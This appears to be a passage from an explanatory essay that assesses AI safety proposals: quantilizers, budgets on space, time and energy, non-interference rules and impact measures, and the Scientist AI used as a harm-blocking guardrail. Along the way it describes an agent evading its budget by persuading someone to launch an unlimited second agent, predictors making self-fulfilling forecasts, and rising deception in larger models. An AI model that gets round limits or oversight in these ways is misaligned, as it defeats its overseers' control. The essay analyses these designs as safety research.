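Designers can also keep an open-ended objective but stop the agent from pursuing it as hard as possible. A quantilizer starts with the plans that people might ordinarily choose, ranks them by its objective, and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. This makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as among the ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a catastrophic plan each time it decides.

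Quantilization weakens premise 1, because the agent no longer maximises, but it relies on the ordinary plans being fairly safe. If 1 per cent of those plans were catastrophic and all the catastrophic ones scored well, the quantilizer could choose one every time. Quantilization also gives up much of the benefit of a very capable machine, since it selects a plan that people might have chosen themselves.

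Heitzig and Potham use a related method, in which the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. In their test with the locked door, if one action had half the expected loss of another, the agent was 32 times as likely to choose it. They avoid full maximisation partly because their measure may leave out some important aspect of power, which the agent could then push to an extreme.

### Budgets and boundaries

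Özkural would also give an agent a fixed budget of space, time and energy, after which it would stop and wait for a new command. He would keep the most curious machines inside a precisely marked region. These limits weaken premise 4, because the agent can't draw freely on resources other people use, and premise 5, because it can do less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists similar precautions, such as training a system in only one field, restricting its actions and letting it plan only a short way ahead.

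It is hard to decide what should count towards an agent's budget. Striking a match takes very little energy but can burn down a forest. An agent with a budget of 100 units could use one to persuade somebody to start a second agent with no limit on its budget. If all the consequences of the first agent's actions counted, it could hardly post a letter, because it couldn't know what the reader would do next.

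Energy and time budgets work best for routine jobs with predictable needs. Özkural's examples include supplying clean water and looking for minerals on Mars. For a job like curing a disease, nobody knows in advance how much energy or time will be enough, so a tight budget could stop the agent just before it succeeded. Short planning horizons also rule out useful long projects.

### What counts as interference?

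A region with a boundary protects outsiders only if nothing harmful crosses it, so Özkural adds a rule against interference. He suggests that an agent could avoid all physical contact with other agents, avoid physically damaging them, or avoid anything that would shorten their lives. A ban on contact would rule out nursing, and a ban on damage would rule out surgery. A strict ban on shortening lives would stop the agent from driving a patient to hospital, because there is a small chance of a crash. If the agent is allowed to weigh that chance against the benefit of treatment, the rule becomes one more objective to maximise.

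Özkural also proposes a more mathematical "prime directive", under which the agent would try to make its actions statistically independent of what happens around other agents. But a useful machine changes what happens around people. If a robot delivers the post, whether a woman reads a letter at breakfast depends on the robot's actions. He admits that an agent with only this rule would be "quite embarrassed in company", so he would add social instincts, such as a tendency to become attached to a particular person and imitate them.

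Every such rule also needs a baseline, a description of what would have happened without the interference. When the bystander is trapped in the corner, an assistant that leaves the box in place hasn't interfered if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing. But it has made things worse if the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, because that assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident.

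Researchers have proposed measures of impact that penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. Heitzig and Potham object that two leading measures are based on what is possible from the agent's point of view, not the human's. If a robot changes the code on a door and remembers the new one, it can still reach everything it could before, but the people who used the door can't. Yang and colleagues add that a bystander may still be able to reach a room but no longer decide when to enter it, for example if the robot opens the door every hour regardless of what anyone asks.

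A rule that worked would remove premise 4 by keeping the agent and other people from interfering with each other. Özkural offers no test of his versions of the rule, and each rules out a good deal of useful work.

### A machine that only answers questions

Özkural's simplest solution is not to build an autonomous agent at all. A machine that answers questions, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, has no goal beyond answering correctly. This removes the agent that all five premises are about. One objection is that a politician might ask how to win an election and receive a plan that ends humanity. Özkural dismisses this as ridiculous science fiction. That outcome may be far-fetched, but the machine could still give a harmful plan, which the politician could carry out himself.

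Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a more detailed design of this kind, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part produces theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Unlike the curious agents that poison water supplies for information, the Scientist AI doesn't act on the world to learn more, though it could still suggest a good experiment to human scientists.

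A predictor can affect the world even if it has no goal of doing so. Suppose it forecasts that a candidate will lose, so her supporters stay at home and she loses. If its training rewarded accurate forecasts about the real world, it could learn to make forecasts that come true because people hear them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of how the predictor's answers affect the world. They would also ask the predictor about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

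Proponents of a less self-centred design argue that a system built this way would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and extra computing brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. But this is an argument for a research plan, so it is much weaker evidence than tests of a working system would be.

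People can also turn a predictor into an agent quite easily. Someone could write a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how much money each would make, carries out the most profitable one and starts again. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would maximise its owner's bank balance. The program supplies an open-ended, self-centred objective that gives no weight to anyone else, so premises 1 to 3 are all true again.

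Bengio and colleagues expect that some operators may deliberately release dangerous agents, because they underestimate the danger, hope to profit or want machines to replace humanity. One use they propose for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability of harm before an agent acts and block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose the limit is one in a million per action. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, each just below the limit, could have nearly a 1 per cent chance of causing harm each day, and about a 63 per cent chance over 100 days. A stricter limit would reduce the danger but block more useful actions, which would give an operator in a hurry a reason to switch the guardrail off.
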